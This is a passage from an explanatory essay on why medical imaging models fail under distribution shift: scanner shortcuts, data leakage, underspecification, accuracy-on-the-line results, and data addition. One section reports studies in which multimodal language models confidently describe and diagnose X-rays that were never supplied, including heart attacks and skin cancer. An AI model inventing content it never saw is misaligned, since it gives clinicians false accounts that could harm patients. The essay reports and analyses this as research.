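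Zhang used only 80 slides, and balanced them by disease and hospital. In balanced data, knowing the hospital does little to predict the disease, so removing that information should lower accuracy only slightly. At hospital A in the earlier example, removing the mark would lower accuracy by ten percentage points. But there is other evidence that the loss can be small. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, trained ten foundation models further so that differences in staining and scanning would affect them less. They measured the effect with PathoROB's robustness index, which is higher when the images a model represents as similar share a tissue type instead of a hospital. The average index rose from 0.72 to 0.87, and the average score on 63 diagnostic and other tasks rose slightly, from 54.9 to 56.6. *Contrastive fine-tuning against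 stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) also reports large gains in robustness with comparatively small changes in how well the models separate disease classes.

In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) found that hospital information affects a model's diagnoses when it helps predict the diagnosis in the training data. They trained classifiers on slides from two hospitals and gradually strengthened the link between hospital and diagnosis, from none to the strongest possible. The test slides never had such a link. Accuracy generally fell as the link in the training data grew stronger, and it fell substantially for most combinations of model and classifier. A standard statistical correction for hospital differences lowered the overall score in 34 of 48 comparisons. Carretero and colleagues suspect that the correction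 can also remove information about the disease.

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compared several ways of separating the two kinds of information during training. These methods improved classification when the spurious correlation in the training data was strong. They also left different amounts of unwanted information in the models, and classification scores did not reflect all of those differences.

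Information inside a model does not always affect its answers, however. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) found a component of an image model that responded more to text in the corner than to the lungs in 62% of 200 chest X-rays. They switched off this component and two others in a model trained for diagnosis. Predictions changed for 9.8% of the images that had shown this problem and 11.7% of the rest. Muhumuza and Kalenzi think other components carry the same information, but the result would look the same if the text had little influence on the diagnosis. To establish that a model uses a shortcut, researchers need to show that changing the irrelevant feature changes its answer.

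### Patterns that people cannot see

Models also use patterns that people can't see even when they look for them, unlike a mark in the corner of an X-ray, which a doctor could notice. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier research in which models predicted patients' recorded race from several kinds of medical scan, although human experts could not perceive any signal of race in the images.

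The ability to predict race becomes a shortcut only if race and diagnosis are linked in the training data and the model uses the link. Suppose doctors had missed a disease more often in one group of patients. The records would wrongly show it as rarer in that group, and a model could match the records better by giving those patients lower scores for the disease. Its test score would rise too, because the test labels contain the same mistakes. Pathology models may also pick up such patterns. Harvard Medical School's *Researchers discover bias* describes cancer models whose performance differed by patients' race, gender and age. The senior author, Kun-Hsing Yu, said this was a surprise because human pathologists cannot be expected to read those characteristics from a slide.

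Patterns that mean nothing to people can still help predict what a photograph shows. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They altered photographs so slightly that people would hardly notice, but enough to make an existing model misclassify them. They then labelled each photograph with the model's wrong answer, so a dog might be labelled "cat", and trained a new model on the results. Nearly all the labels were wrong to a person, yet the new model classified unaltered photographs much better than chance. The faint patterns in the altered dog photographs must therefore also occur in photographs of real cats.

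*Seeing Beyond the Lesion* (2026) gives a medical example. Surgeons sometimes miss the diseased area when they take a brain biopsy, and pathologists usually cannot diagnose the disease from the surrounding tissue. The researchers tested whether foundation models could, using 245 slides from 186 patients. The models could predict the broad category of disease, but the size of the slide alone predicted it almost as well. When the researchers restricted the task to finer distinctions that slide size could not explain, the models still did better than chance. The tissue therefore probably contains information about the disease that pathologists don't use.

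Refusing to use any pattern that people can't see would therefore mean giving up some correct diagnoses. But it is hard to know when such a pattern will stop working. A doctor who knows that a model responds to a shadow on the lung can be careful with a patient whose old scar casts a similar shadow. If the model responds to an invisible texture, the doctor can't tell whether a patient's image contains that texture or something else that triggers the same response. A new scanner might also remove the texture without visibly changing the image. The hospital could discover the problem by comparing the model's answers with later diagnoses, but by then some patients would already have received wrong answers.

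### When the answer leaks into the data

Data leakage occurs when a model gets information about the answers during training or testing that it won't have in real use. In the earlier example, the mark would keep helping the model at hospital A as long as doctors there sent patients to the same scanners. A model that depends on leaked information, however, can fail on new patients even at the hospital that supplied its data.

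Leakage can come from treatment. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, and Zech and colleagues note that these tubes frequently appear in the NIH X-rays labelled as showing a collapsed lung. A model could score well by detecting the tube. It might then miss untreated patients in an emergency department, who most need a diagnosis. Testing the model at a second hospital might not reveal this, because doctors there use chest tubes too. DeGrave and colleagues likewise warn that a good result on outside data does not prove that a model relies on signs of disease.

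Leakage also occurs when the same patient is in both the training and test data. The NIH collection has 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients, an average of about 3.6 each. If developers split it at random by image, many test patients would also have X-rays in the training set, and a model could score well partly by recognising them. Zech and colleagues avoided this by keeping all of a patient's X-rays on the same side of the split. Testing on patients from another hospital also prevents this overlap, but when Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 705 studies in *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, they could confirm an independent external test in only 173 (24.5%).

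Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text from the internet, which may include published test questions and their answers. A model can then get a question right because it has stored the answer, even if it could not solve a new question of the same kind.

### Right answers without the image

Many language models now accept images, and developers report their accuracy on medical questions that come with a scan or photograph. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu et al., 2025) tested six models with and without the images. On questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 80.9% with the images and 67.6% without them. On questions from *JAMA*, another medical journal, it scored 86.6% with them and 82.9% without. Answering correctly without the image is not necessarily a fault, because the questions describe the patient's symptoms and history,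 and a doctor could sometimes make the diagnosis from those alone. But a high score on the *JAMA* questions is weak evidence that a model interprets images well.

Gu and colleagues then selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Each had five options, so random guessing would give 20% accuracy. The table shows GPT-5's accuracy when the researchers also changed the options.

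| | With image | Without image |
|---|---|---|
| Original options | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Options in a new order | 70.9% | 32.0% |
| All wrong options replaced with irrelevant ones | 90.9% | 20.0% |

Without the image, GPT-5 did much better than chance on the original questions, but no better than chance once the researchers replaced the wrong options. It had apparently relied on the particular set of options, perhaps because it had memorized some of the questions or because writers choose wrong answers in predictable ways. The effect of reordering is less certain, since a drop from 37.7% to 32.0% is only ten questions. An older model, GPT-4o, scored just 3.4% without the images because it usually refused to answer, which was the right thing to do but counted as an error.

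In another test, Gu and colleagues took 40 questions and replaced each image with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They interpret the drop as a sign that models rely on learned pairings of images and answers, though they acknowledge that the new images may have been harder. GPT-5 was still using the images to some extent, because if it had ignored them, it would have kept giving its original answers and scored no more than about 17%.

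In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions about images, such as what type of fracture was visible in an X-ray, without supplying the images. They call an answer a mirage if it describes the missing image without any sign of doubt. The leading models they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. With the extra instructions that researchers often use in tests, most models did so 90–100% of the time.

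Asadi and colleagues repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose medical images that did not exist. It sometimes answered that the image was missing or normal, but overall it more often diagnosed disease, including heart attacks and skin cancer. Such diagnoses could harm patients if an image fails to upload and nobody notices.

To measure how much of a test score a model could get without the images, Asadi and colleagues defined the mirage score:

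mirage score = accuracy without the images / accuracy with the images

GPT-5.1, for example, got 43.9% of questions right (877 of 2,000) without images on a medical test called MedXpertQA-MM. It got 65.5% right with the images, so its mirage score was 0.67. Across four leading models and six tests, models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy without the images. The averages for individual tests ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical tests at the upper end.

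The mirage score does not subtract lucky guesses, so these percentages should be read with care. One of the medical tests, VQA-RAD, consists of 430 yes-or-no questions. A model that was right 70% of the time with the images and guessed at random without them would have a mirage score of 0.71. A high mirage score shows that the test is a poor measure of image reading, but not how often the model ignores an image when it has one. Asadi and colleagues say they do not claim that models never use images.

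Asadi and colleagues trained a small language model that could not accept images on the public questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray test. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading models they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Judged by accuracy alone, it was the best chest X-ray reader in the comparison, but it could only have been using patterns in the wording and construction of the questions.

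Questions that models can answer without images are hard to remove from a test. Test designers often look for them by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. GPT-5.1 generally did worse with that instruction than when the image was left out without comment, so this check can miss some of the questions. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image and without being told to guess. This left only 23–26% of the questions in each of three tests, and GPT-5.1's accuracy on one of them, a microscopy test, fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. Guessing would give 20%, so the remaining questions are probably unusually hard or misleading, and 15.4% is not a fair estimate of the model's ability to read images. The models' ranking also changed on two of the three tests, so the original scores may not show which model reads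 images best.

### What newer models have changed

Newer models appear to be better at the task. Gu and colleagues found that accuracy improved modestly from one generation to the next, even under their stricter conditions. But better test scores have not always made models less likely to invent images. Asadi and colleagues found that the newest version of a model could have a higher mirage rate than older versions.

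Both teams tested models from 2025 or earlier, so their figures may not apply to the latest ones. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 19,004 examples and still found mirage rates between 57.3% and 75.0%. The rate fell to about 6–7% with a separate check that compares the question with the image and withholds the answer if the two don't seem to match.

Developers can also train a model to decline a question when it doesn't have the right image. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) paired each training question with the right image, a blank image and two kinds of wrong image, and trained models to answer only when given the right one. Across ten base models, the share of unsupported answers fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. The models no longer described blank images, but they sometimes still answered when given an image of the right kind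 that belonged to a different question. They also declined some questions that came with the right image. A model that always declines when the image is missing might still answer from the wording of the question when the image is there.

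## Does a higher test score predict better behaviour in new conditions?

In the two-hospital example, the training data favoured the scanner's mark, but models can also fail in new conditions when nothing in the data favours the wrong pattern. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes training procedures that can return many models that score equally well on the test but behave differently elsewhere. The paper calls this underspecification.

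One of their examples is a simple epidemic model with two unknowns, the rate β at which infected people pass on the disease and the number of days D they stay infectious. While nearly everyone can still catch the disease, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D. Early case counts therefore determine this difference, but not β and D separately. If infections grow at 0.2 a day, β could be 0.3 and D 10 days, or β could be 1.2 and D one day. Both pairs fit the early counts equally well, but the first leads to a peak with about 30% of the population infected at once, and the second to a peak with about 1.5%.

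### Same training, same score, different behaviour

To test whether this happens with large image models, D'Amour and colleagues trained a standard one, ResNet-50, fifty times on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The runs differed only in the random seed, a number that determines the random choices in training, such as the model's starting values. They also made thirty versions of BiT, a larger model already trained on a much bigger collection. They gave all the models stress tests, which check behaviour that the ordinary test does not. Some used distorted copies of the ImageNet test photographs, and another, ObjectNet, showed everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. The spread in the table is the standard deviation between versions, in percentage points.

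| Test | ResNet-50 accuracy | Spread | BiT accuracy | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 51.5% | 0.8 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 | 72.3% | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

The fifty ResNet-50 models scored almost the same on ordinary photographs, but their scores on pixelated ones were spread more than twenty times as widely. If those scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst models were about ten points apart. A model's score on ordinary photographs gave no clear indication of its score on the distorted ones. However, all fifty models did far worse on pixelated photographs than on ordinary ones. Underspecification explains the differences between the models, but not this shared loss of about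 56 points, which is much larger.

In the medical case, D'Amour and colleagues made ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The versions again differed only in their random starting values. Their AUCs varied more on pictures from a type of camera that was not in the training data than on the ordinary test set. Some extra variation was expected by chance, because there were only 287 pictures from the new camera, compared with 3,712 in the ordinary test set. But even after allowing for the smaller sample, chance would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time (p = 0.007). Two of the versions had similar calibration on the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one. A hospital with the new camera could therefore get a well-calibrated or a badly calibrated model, depending on the random starting values.

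Another experiment compared how models ranked in familiar and new conditions. The researchers built 1,000 models that predict pressure inside the eye from a person's genes. Many genetic variants nearly always occur in groups, so one variant can represent its group, and each model used a different selection of representatives. The models did about equally well on British people like those in the training data, but their performance varied much more on people from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Picking a model for people from other backgrounds by its British score would therefore have been little better than picking one at random.

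D'Amour and colleagues distinguish these failures from shortcuts that a model has to use to get the best score. The mark at hospital A was such a shortcut, so every well-trained model would have used it. Suppose instead that the mark had appeared exactly when the shadow on the lung did. A model that used only the shadow would then have scored just as well as one that used only the mark, and the random seed might have determined which one the developers got. They could have had the better model without losing any accuracy, but they couldn't have recognised it from its score.

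### Why the score cannot choose

In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) argue that, without further assumptions, we cannot tell from a test score which model will do better under a distribution shift. In their example, the training photographs show birds in nature and cars in cities. A model can label them correctly by recognising either the object or the background. A test set from the same source contains the same pairings, so both kinds of model get the same score. Their answers differ only when the pairing changes, for example when a bird appears in a street.

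We know that the model should go by the object because we know what the labels mean. If the task had been to label the scenery, the photographs and labels would be the same, but the other model would be right about the bird in the street. Choosing by test score alone would select the same model for both tasks, so the choice would be wrong for one of them. Teney and colleagues note that preferring shape is not always right either, since colour may matter more for traffic signs.

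The missing information can come from an expert who knows which features matter, from training data gathered in several settings, or from labelled cases in the new conditions. Labelled cases only help if they include some where the patterns disagree. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared methods for correcting shortcuts when the data for choosing between models had the same spurious correlation as the training data. The choice was unreliable because very few cases broke the correlation.

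Teney and colleagues show that a model with a higher test score need not perform better under a shift, but they don't establish how often higher-scoring models fail to do so in practice.

### Accuracy on the line

There is strong evidence that models with higher test scores often do better in new conditions. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks. For each shift, they took models trained on the same kind of data and plotted each one as a point, with its accuracy on familiar test cases on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on shifted cases on the vertical axis. On many shifts, the points lay almost exactly on a rising straight line.

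The axes do not show plain percentages. An improvement from 98% to 99% halves the errors, while one from 50% to 51% hardly changes them, so equal steps in accuracy are not equally large improvements. Miller and colleagues used the probit transform, which replaces an accuracy with the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. On these axes, the relation is

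probit(shifted accuracy) = slope × probit(familiar accuracy) + offset

For example, if the line relating the two accuracies on a probit scale has a slope of 0.7 and no offset, a model with 90% accuracy on familiar data would have 81.5% on shifted data, and one with 95% would have 87.5%. Both models would lose accuracy, but the second would still be more accurate than the first.

The table gives R², the share of the variation in transformed shifted accuracy that the line accounts for. A value of 1 means every point is on the line.

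| Familiar and shifted cases | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10); a new set collected in a similar way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet; a new set collected in a similar way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002–2013; the worst region in 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras; cameras in new places, models first trained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
| The same cameras, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

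If a line like this holds, the model with the highest score in familiar conditions is also the best choice for the new ones, and nobody has to know in advance what will change. This is the best reason to pursue accuracy even when conditions will change. Miller and colleagues found that changing a model's design or training time moved it along the line but rarely off it.

These results are compatible with those from the fifty ResNet-50 models, whose ordinary scores differed by only about 0.1 points. Miller and colleagues compared models whose scores differed far more. A line can predict the order of models that are ten points apart but fail to predict the order of models that are nearly tied. Miller and colleagues conjecture that for shifts like the first one in the table, each model's shifted accuracy is within one percentage point of the line. Even then, one model could fall above the line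 and another below it, so a model predicted to lead by less than two points could score lower than the other.

Miller and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. Suppose the cases in two classes form two round clouds of points in a space with d dimensions, one for each feature, and a simple model divides the space with a flat boundary. The shift may bring the clouds closer together or spread them out, and it also pushes them in a random direction. If d is large, a random direction is almost certainly nearly parallel to any given model's boundary, so the push moves few points across it. The other changes affect all the models in the same way. The models therefore lie close to a line, and their distance from it shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

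This explanation assumes that the direction of the shift is unrelated to the models. Miller and colleagues show that the relation can be far from linear if an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction. A shortcut can have a similar effect without an adversary. If a model relies on a scanner's mark and the new hospital uses the mark differently, the shift is in exactly the direction to which the model is sensitive.

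Miller and colleagues found exceptions to the link between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data. In one, models that detect breast cancer in tissue slides were tested on slides from a hospital that was not in the training data. Among models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. Some artificial distortions also weakened the link. R² was 0.44 with one kind of random noise, but 0.93 when the noise varied in the same way as the original images. Miller and colleagues say that researchers should not work only on improving accuracy on familiar data.

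### When the line bends

Sometimes the new conditions contain the same kinds of cases in different proportions, which researchers call a subpopulation shift. Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, trained 500 models on each of several datasets in which about 90% of the cases belonged to a majority group and 10% to a minority. In one, most cats were indoors and most dogs outdoors, and the minority consisted of outdoor cats and indoor dogs. Familiar test cases had the same 90/10 mix, while the shifted ones were half and half. If a model's accuracy is M on the majority and m on the minority, then

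familiar accuracy = 0.9M + 0.1m
shifted accuracy = 0.5M + 0.5m

Suppose the majority group makes up 90% of the familiar test data but only half of the shifted data, and the minority group makes up the rest. A model that is right on 90% of the majority and 70% of the minority has a familiar accuracy of 88% and a shifted accuracy of 80%. A second model that is right on 96% of the majority and 50% of the minority has a higher familiar accuracy, 91.4%, but a lower shifted accuracy, 73%. With these proportions, a change of model raises familiar accuracy and lowers shifted accuracy whenever the drop in minority accuracy is between one and nine times the gain in majority accuracy.

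Liang and colleagues found that their models lay close to a moon-shaped curve. Where there was a spurious correlation, part of the curve sloped downwards, and along that part models that were better on the majority were consistently worse on the minority. Probit axes straightened the curve for datasets without a spurious correlation but not for those with one. To test whether the correlation was the cause, the team strengthened it in steps while keeping the number of training images and the sizes of the two groups the same. The curve became more pronounced with each step.

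### When the line reverses

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found conditions in which models with higher accuracy on familiar data have lower accuracy on shifted data. They used satellite images in which the region of the world was linked to the kind of object shown, and gave each training image a wrong label with probability 0.5. They trained over 400 models in all. Among models that fitted every noisy label exactly, the relation between familiar and shifted accuracy was negative. With correct labels, it was positive, even though region and object were still linked. It was also positive, though weaker, for models that had noisy labels but did not fit them all, for instance because training stopped early. In an experiment with coloured handwritten digits, the relation was similarly positive when few labels were wrong and negative when many were.

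They also prove a result about linear models, which multiply each feature by a weight, add up the results and answer "yes" if the sum is positive. Some features carry the signal, and the rest are nuisance features with no bearing on the answer. The shift changes only the nuisance features, each independently of the others. Suppose a model uses k of them. The proof needs three conditions:

- The weight on each of these k features has a size between τ and M, where τ is above zero.
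- On average, the shift pushes against the weights and lowers the sum by at least γ per unit of weight.
- Before the shift, no "yes" case has a sum above C, and C is at most τγk.

The probability that the shift changes a given "yes" to "no" is then at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

Γ = k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²)

and σ describes how much the shift varies at random in each feature. The conditions are sufficient because the k weights add up to at least τk, so the average push is at least τγk, which is as large as any sum it has to overcome. The random variation partly cancels out and grows only with √k. If all the weights are 0.1, γ is 0.5, σ is 1 and C is 3, a model that uses 100 nuisance features will get at least 86% of its "yes" cases wrong after the shift. With 200 such features, the figure is over 99.99%.

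The signal points to the true answer, so a model can fit a wrong label exactly only by giving weight to nuisance features that happen to single out that example. A spurious feature can make this worse. It is often easier to learn than the real signal, and once a model relies on it, the model treats the features that matter like nuisance features.

The proof shows how a model can do well on familiar cases and badly on shifted ones, but the evidence that models with higher test scores do worse on shifted cases comes mainly from the experiments. Having half the labels wrong is also an extreme case. Developers can reduce the risk by correcting wrong labels or stopping training before the model memorises them.

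### Reversals inside a pooled test

A correlation between accuracy in familiar and new conditions may not hold for every kind of case in the new conditions. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models to say whether a chest X-ray showed anything abnormal, then tested them on 71,433 images from a source outside the training data. Across models, the correlation between accuracy on familiar images and accuracy on the new ones was 0.86. The team then used a computer search to find the new images on which this correlation was lowest. On a subset of 55,000 images, 77% of the total, it was −0.60, meaning that models with higher accuracy on familiar images tended to have lower accuracy on this subset.

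A correlation can be negative on most of the images and positive overall because it measures direction, not size. If a better-scoring model gains 20 points on 23% of the images and loses two points on the other 77%, its overall accuracy rises by about three points. The result therefore shows that the better models' higher scores came from a minority of patients, but it doesn't show that those models did much worse on the rest.

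A search through enough subsets will find some with unusual correlations by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues used some models to choose the images and different ones to measure the correlation. The result also held, though more weakly, when the two groups had different designs. The correlation stayed positive in randomly chosen subsets and was near zero on the images that models most often got wrong, so the chosen images were not simply the hardest. A subset with a clearly negative correlation made up about 40% of the images in one set of tissue slides, but only 6% in a test with drawings of objects. They conclude that the positive correlation *can* be an artefact of pooling, so it may still be real for some shifts.

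For general models that accept both images and text, the study found mostly strong positive correlations, between 0.62 and 1.00, between scores on familiar and shifted data. It cautions against treating this as evidence of robustness. These models had no specific training on the familiar data and may have already seen all the public datasets, so the distinction between familiar and shifted data may not apply to them.

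### Predicting accuracy without labels

Even where the line holds, a hospital needs its slope and offset to work out how accurate a model will be on its own patients. Finding them normally takes labelled cases from the new conditions. Baek, Jiang and colleagues, in *Agreement-on-the-line*, found that the slope and offset can be estimated without labels, from how often pairs of neural networks give the same answer. When accuracy follows a line, agreement does too, with nearly the same slope and offset.

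But two models can agree because they make the same mistake. Liang and colleagues found that when the training data contained a spurious correlation, accuracy estimates based on agreement between models were systematically too high, probably because the models had all learned the same shortcut.

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten methods of predicting accuracy without labels, using 1,444 models and 29 shifted datasets. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual performance for three of them. One uses agreement, another counts the cases where a model's confidence is above a threshold, and the third measures how far apart a model places the classes it predicts.

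| Shifted cases | Agreement | Confidence | Separation of classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificially distorted photographs | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Satellite images, new years and regions | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Online comments, different groups of people | 0.82 | 0.81 | −0.85 |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | −0.64 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Chest X-rays of women who were ill | −0.53 | 0.05 | 0.78 |

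All three methods work on artificial distortions, the most common test of such methods in earlier research, but none works on every natural shift. A negative value means that the method tends to rank worse models higher. The exact values for chest X-rays are uncertain because they come from only 30 models and a deliberately difficult group. But a hospital that chose its method by the results on distorted photographs would have chosen agreement, which ranked models in roughly the wrong order on both medical datasets.

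### What a gap of a few points tells a buyer

Suppose a hospital is choosing between model A, which is right on 94% of 1,000 test cases, and model B, which is right on 91% of another 1,000 from the same population. The gap is about 2.5 times its standard error, so A is probably better on cases of that kind. If both models were trained on the same data, and the hospital's patients differ from the test cases only in ways unrelated to a shortcut, Miller and colleagues' results suggest that A will probably be better for those patients too. If the gap were half a percentage point, the hospital would have little reason to prefer either model.

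Models from different companies usually have different training data, so they may not lie on the same line. Miller and colleagues found that models trained on ImageNet and applied directly to CIFAR-10 photographs followed a different line from models trained on CIFAR-10, and lost less accuracy under the shift. If A's line has a slope of 0.7 and B's a slope of 0.9, with no offset, A's three-point lead on the test will become a deficit of more than two points at the hospital, where A's accuracy will be about 86% and B's about 89%. A's lead on the test could also come from a shortcut that B did not learn.

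The hospital can find out by running both models on a few hundred of its own labelled cases, including enough from any group it is worried about. The result will apply only to the two models it tested. If the company retrains A on the same data with a new seed, the new version may also score 94% on the company's test but behave differently on the hospital's scanners, so the hospital would have to test again.

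## Can more training data remove the problem?

When a model fails in new conditions, developers often collect more training data. This helps if the model had too few examples to learn from. It may not help if a wrong pattern fits the examples as well as the right one, or better.

### More cases from the same hospital

In the two-hospital example, the scanner's mark matches the diagnosis in 95% of cases at hospital A, and the shadow on the lung matches it in 85%. Suppose a developer has only 20 cases from A and picks whichever feature matches more of them. The shadow will match more cases in about 8% of such samples, and the two will tie in another 13%. More data reduces this sampling error. The standard error of the mark's match rate falls from about five percentage points with 20 cases to half a point with 2,000 and 0.02 points with a million. With 2,000 cases, the developer will almost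 certainly pick the mark, and with a million there is no doubt that the mark predicts the diagnosis better at A.

The developer also doesn't know whether the mark will match the diagnosis anywhere else, and can't find out from any number of cases from A, because doctors there send most of the patients they think are ill to one scanner. Statisticians call a quantity unidentified if even an unlimited amount of the available data would not determine it, as with the mark's match rate at hospital B. More data from A even does slight harm, because a developer with 20 cases has some chance of picking the shadow by luck, and more cases reduce that chance.

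In the epidemic example, too, more counts from the first weeks would not help distinguish between the two explanations. Counts from later in the epidemic, when fewer people can still catch the disease, would help, because data are useful here only where the two explanations make different predictions.

### Adding cases from a second hospital

Suppose a share q of the training data comes from hospital B, where the scanners print the mark on a random half of the images. In the combined data, the mark matches the diagnosis in this share of cases:

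0.95(1 − q) + 0.50q = 0.95 − 0.45q

The shadow still matches it in 85%. The mark and the shadow are equally accurate when q is 0.10/0.45, or about 22%. The most accurate yes-or-no rule for the combined data is to follow the mark below that share and the shadow above it. A developer with 2,000 cases from A needs about 570 from B to reach this point, and one with a million needs about 286,000. Collecting more data from A therefore makes the problem harder to fix, unless the developer gives each case from B extra weight in training.

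Above 22%, the mark still influences a model that gives each patient a probability. With half the data from each hospital, the mark matches the diagnosis in 72.5% of cases, so it still helps predict the diagnosis. If half of B's patients are ill, a patient there whose X-ray shows the shadow has an 85% chance of being ill, with or without the mark. The model that best fits the combined data would put the chance at 94% with the mark and 68% without it. Its yes-or-no answers would be as accurate as those based on the shadow alone, but its probabilities would be wrong for nearly every patient.

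The calculation also assumes that the model can't identify which hospital an image came from, although Zech and colleagues' model nearly always could. A model that can do this would fit the combined data best by using the mark on A's images and the shadow on B's. It would be right for 95% of patients at A and 85% at B, and the developer might conclude that the extra data had solved the problem. At a third hospital with images like A's but a different way of assigning patients to scanners, the model would use the mark and fail again.

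### When another hospital's data do harm

Data from a second hospital can also create a misleading clue that neither hospital's data contains on its own. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) looked for this in four public collections of chest X-rays, using nine yes-or-no questions such as whether an image shows pneumonia. They trained some models on one hospital's collection and others on that collection plus a second, then tested all of them on held-out images from both hospitals. Adding the second collection therefore made the training data more like the test data. For each model, they measured accuracy separately for ill and healthy patients at each hospital and reported the lowest of the four figures, called worst-group accuracy.

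Adding the second hospital's images to the training data lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons, or 43%. When the researchers instead replaced some of the first hospital's images with the second's, keeping the total the same, worst-group accuracy fell in 51%. The larger number of images had evidently offset some of the harm.

The harm can arise because diseases are more common in some collections than in others, so a model can use the hospital as a clue to the diagnosis, as Zech and colleagues demonstrated. About 6.8% of the images in one collection had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.3% in another. Even a model that was given only an 8-by-8-pixel square from the middle of each image correctly identified which of four collections it came from 73% of the time.

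A model that uses this clue should become more accurate on ill patients at the hospital with more disease and on healthy patients at the other hospital, and less accurate on everyone else. Accuracy changed this way in 37 of the 47 comparisons where adding the second hospital's data did harm, so the clue is a good explanation for most of the harm. The size of the harm is harder to judge. For pneumonia, the median worst-group accuracy was 16%, so many of these models were already missing most of the patients in that group. A model also tends to answer "yes" less often when the added data contain few ill patients, so lowering the threshold for a "yes" might have recovered part of the loss.

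The effect also depended on the disease. Extra data almost always helped models detect an enlarged heart, even though the condition's frequency ranged from 2.5% to 17.1% between collections. Pneumonia models, however, seldom improved and often got much worse. Compton and colleagues suggest that an enlarged heart is easier to recognise, so information about the hospital is less useful to a model.

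One remedy is to discard healthy patients' images from the hospital with less disease until the two hospitals' disease rates match. This improved the combined model in 45 of the 47 cases where adding the second hospital's data had hurt, but the improved model beat the one trained on a single hospital in only 33 of those. In the 61 cases where the second hospital's data had helped, matching the rates made the model worse 26 times, probably because it threw away useful data.

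Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, ask how a hospital could choose in advance whose data to add. They trained models to predict deaths in intensive care at 12 American hospitals, using 1,500 patients from each. Adding hospital 443's patients to hospital 243's raised the AUC at 243 by 0.08, but adding them to hospital 420's lowered the AUC there by 0.01. The researchers then measured how different two hospitals were by how easily a simple model could be trained to tell their patient records apart.

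For hospital 199, a model trained only on its own patients had an AUC of 0.842. Adding the three closest hospitals raised this to 0.855, adding the three furthest lowered it to 0.826, and adding the same number of patients from a mixture of hospitals left it at 0.842. But a hospital's distance only roughly predicts the change in AUC. The correlation between them was −0.30, so distance accounts for about 9% of the variation. The differences at hospital 199 are also small for a test on 400 patients, few of whom died.

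A hospital's own data are sometimes the worse choice. At hospital 73, a model trained on hospital 199's patients had an AUC 0.06 higher than one trained on 73's own. Only 1.9% of patients at hospital 73 died, or about 28 in a training set of 1,500, so the model trained there may have had too few deaths to learn from. In that case, sampling error would have hurt performance more than the difference between the hospitals did. Shen and colleagues also found that a type of neural network improved slightly at hospital 443 even when the added data came from the three furthest hospitals, which fits the common view that such models benefit more from extra data.

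### A few examples among tens of thousands

At hospital A, the mark appeared on a large share of the images. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) tested whether a pattern on only a handful of images can affect a model trained on a large collection. They used three collections of 50,000 or 60,000 small pictures. They added a fixed pattern, such as a small square or faint noise, to a few training pictures from one class, for example handwritten zeros. After training, they added the same pattern to test pictures and counted how often the model's probability for "zero" rose by more than ten percentage points.

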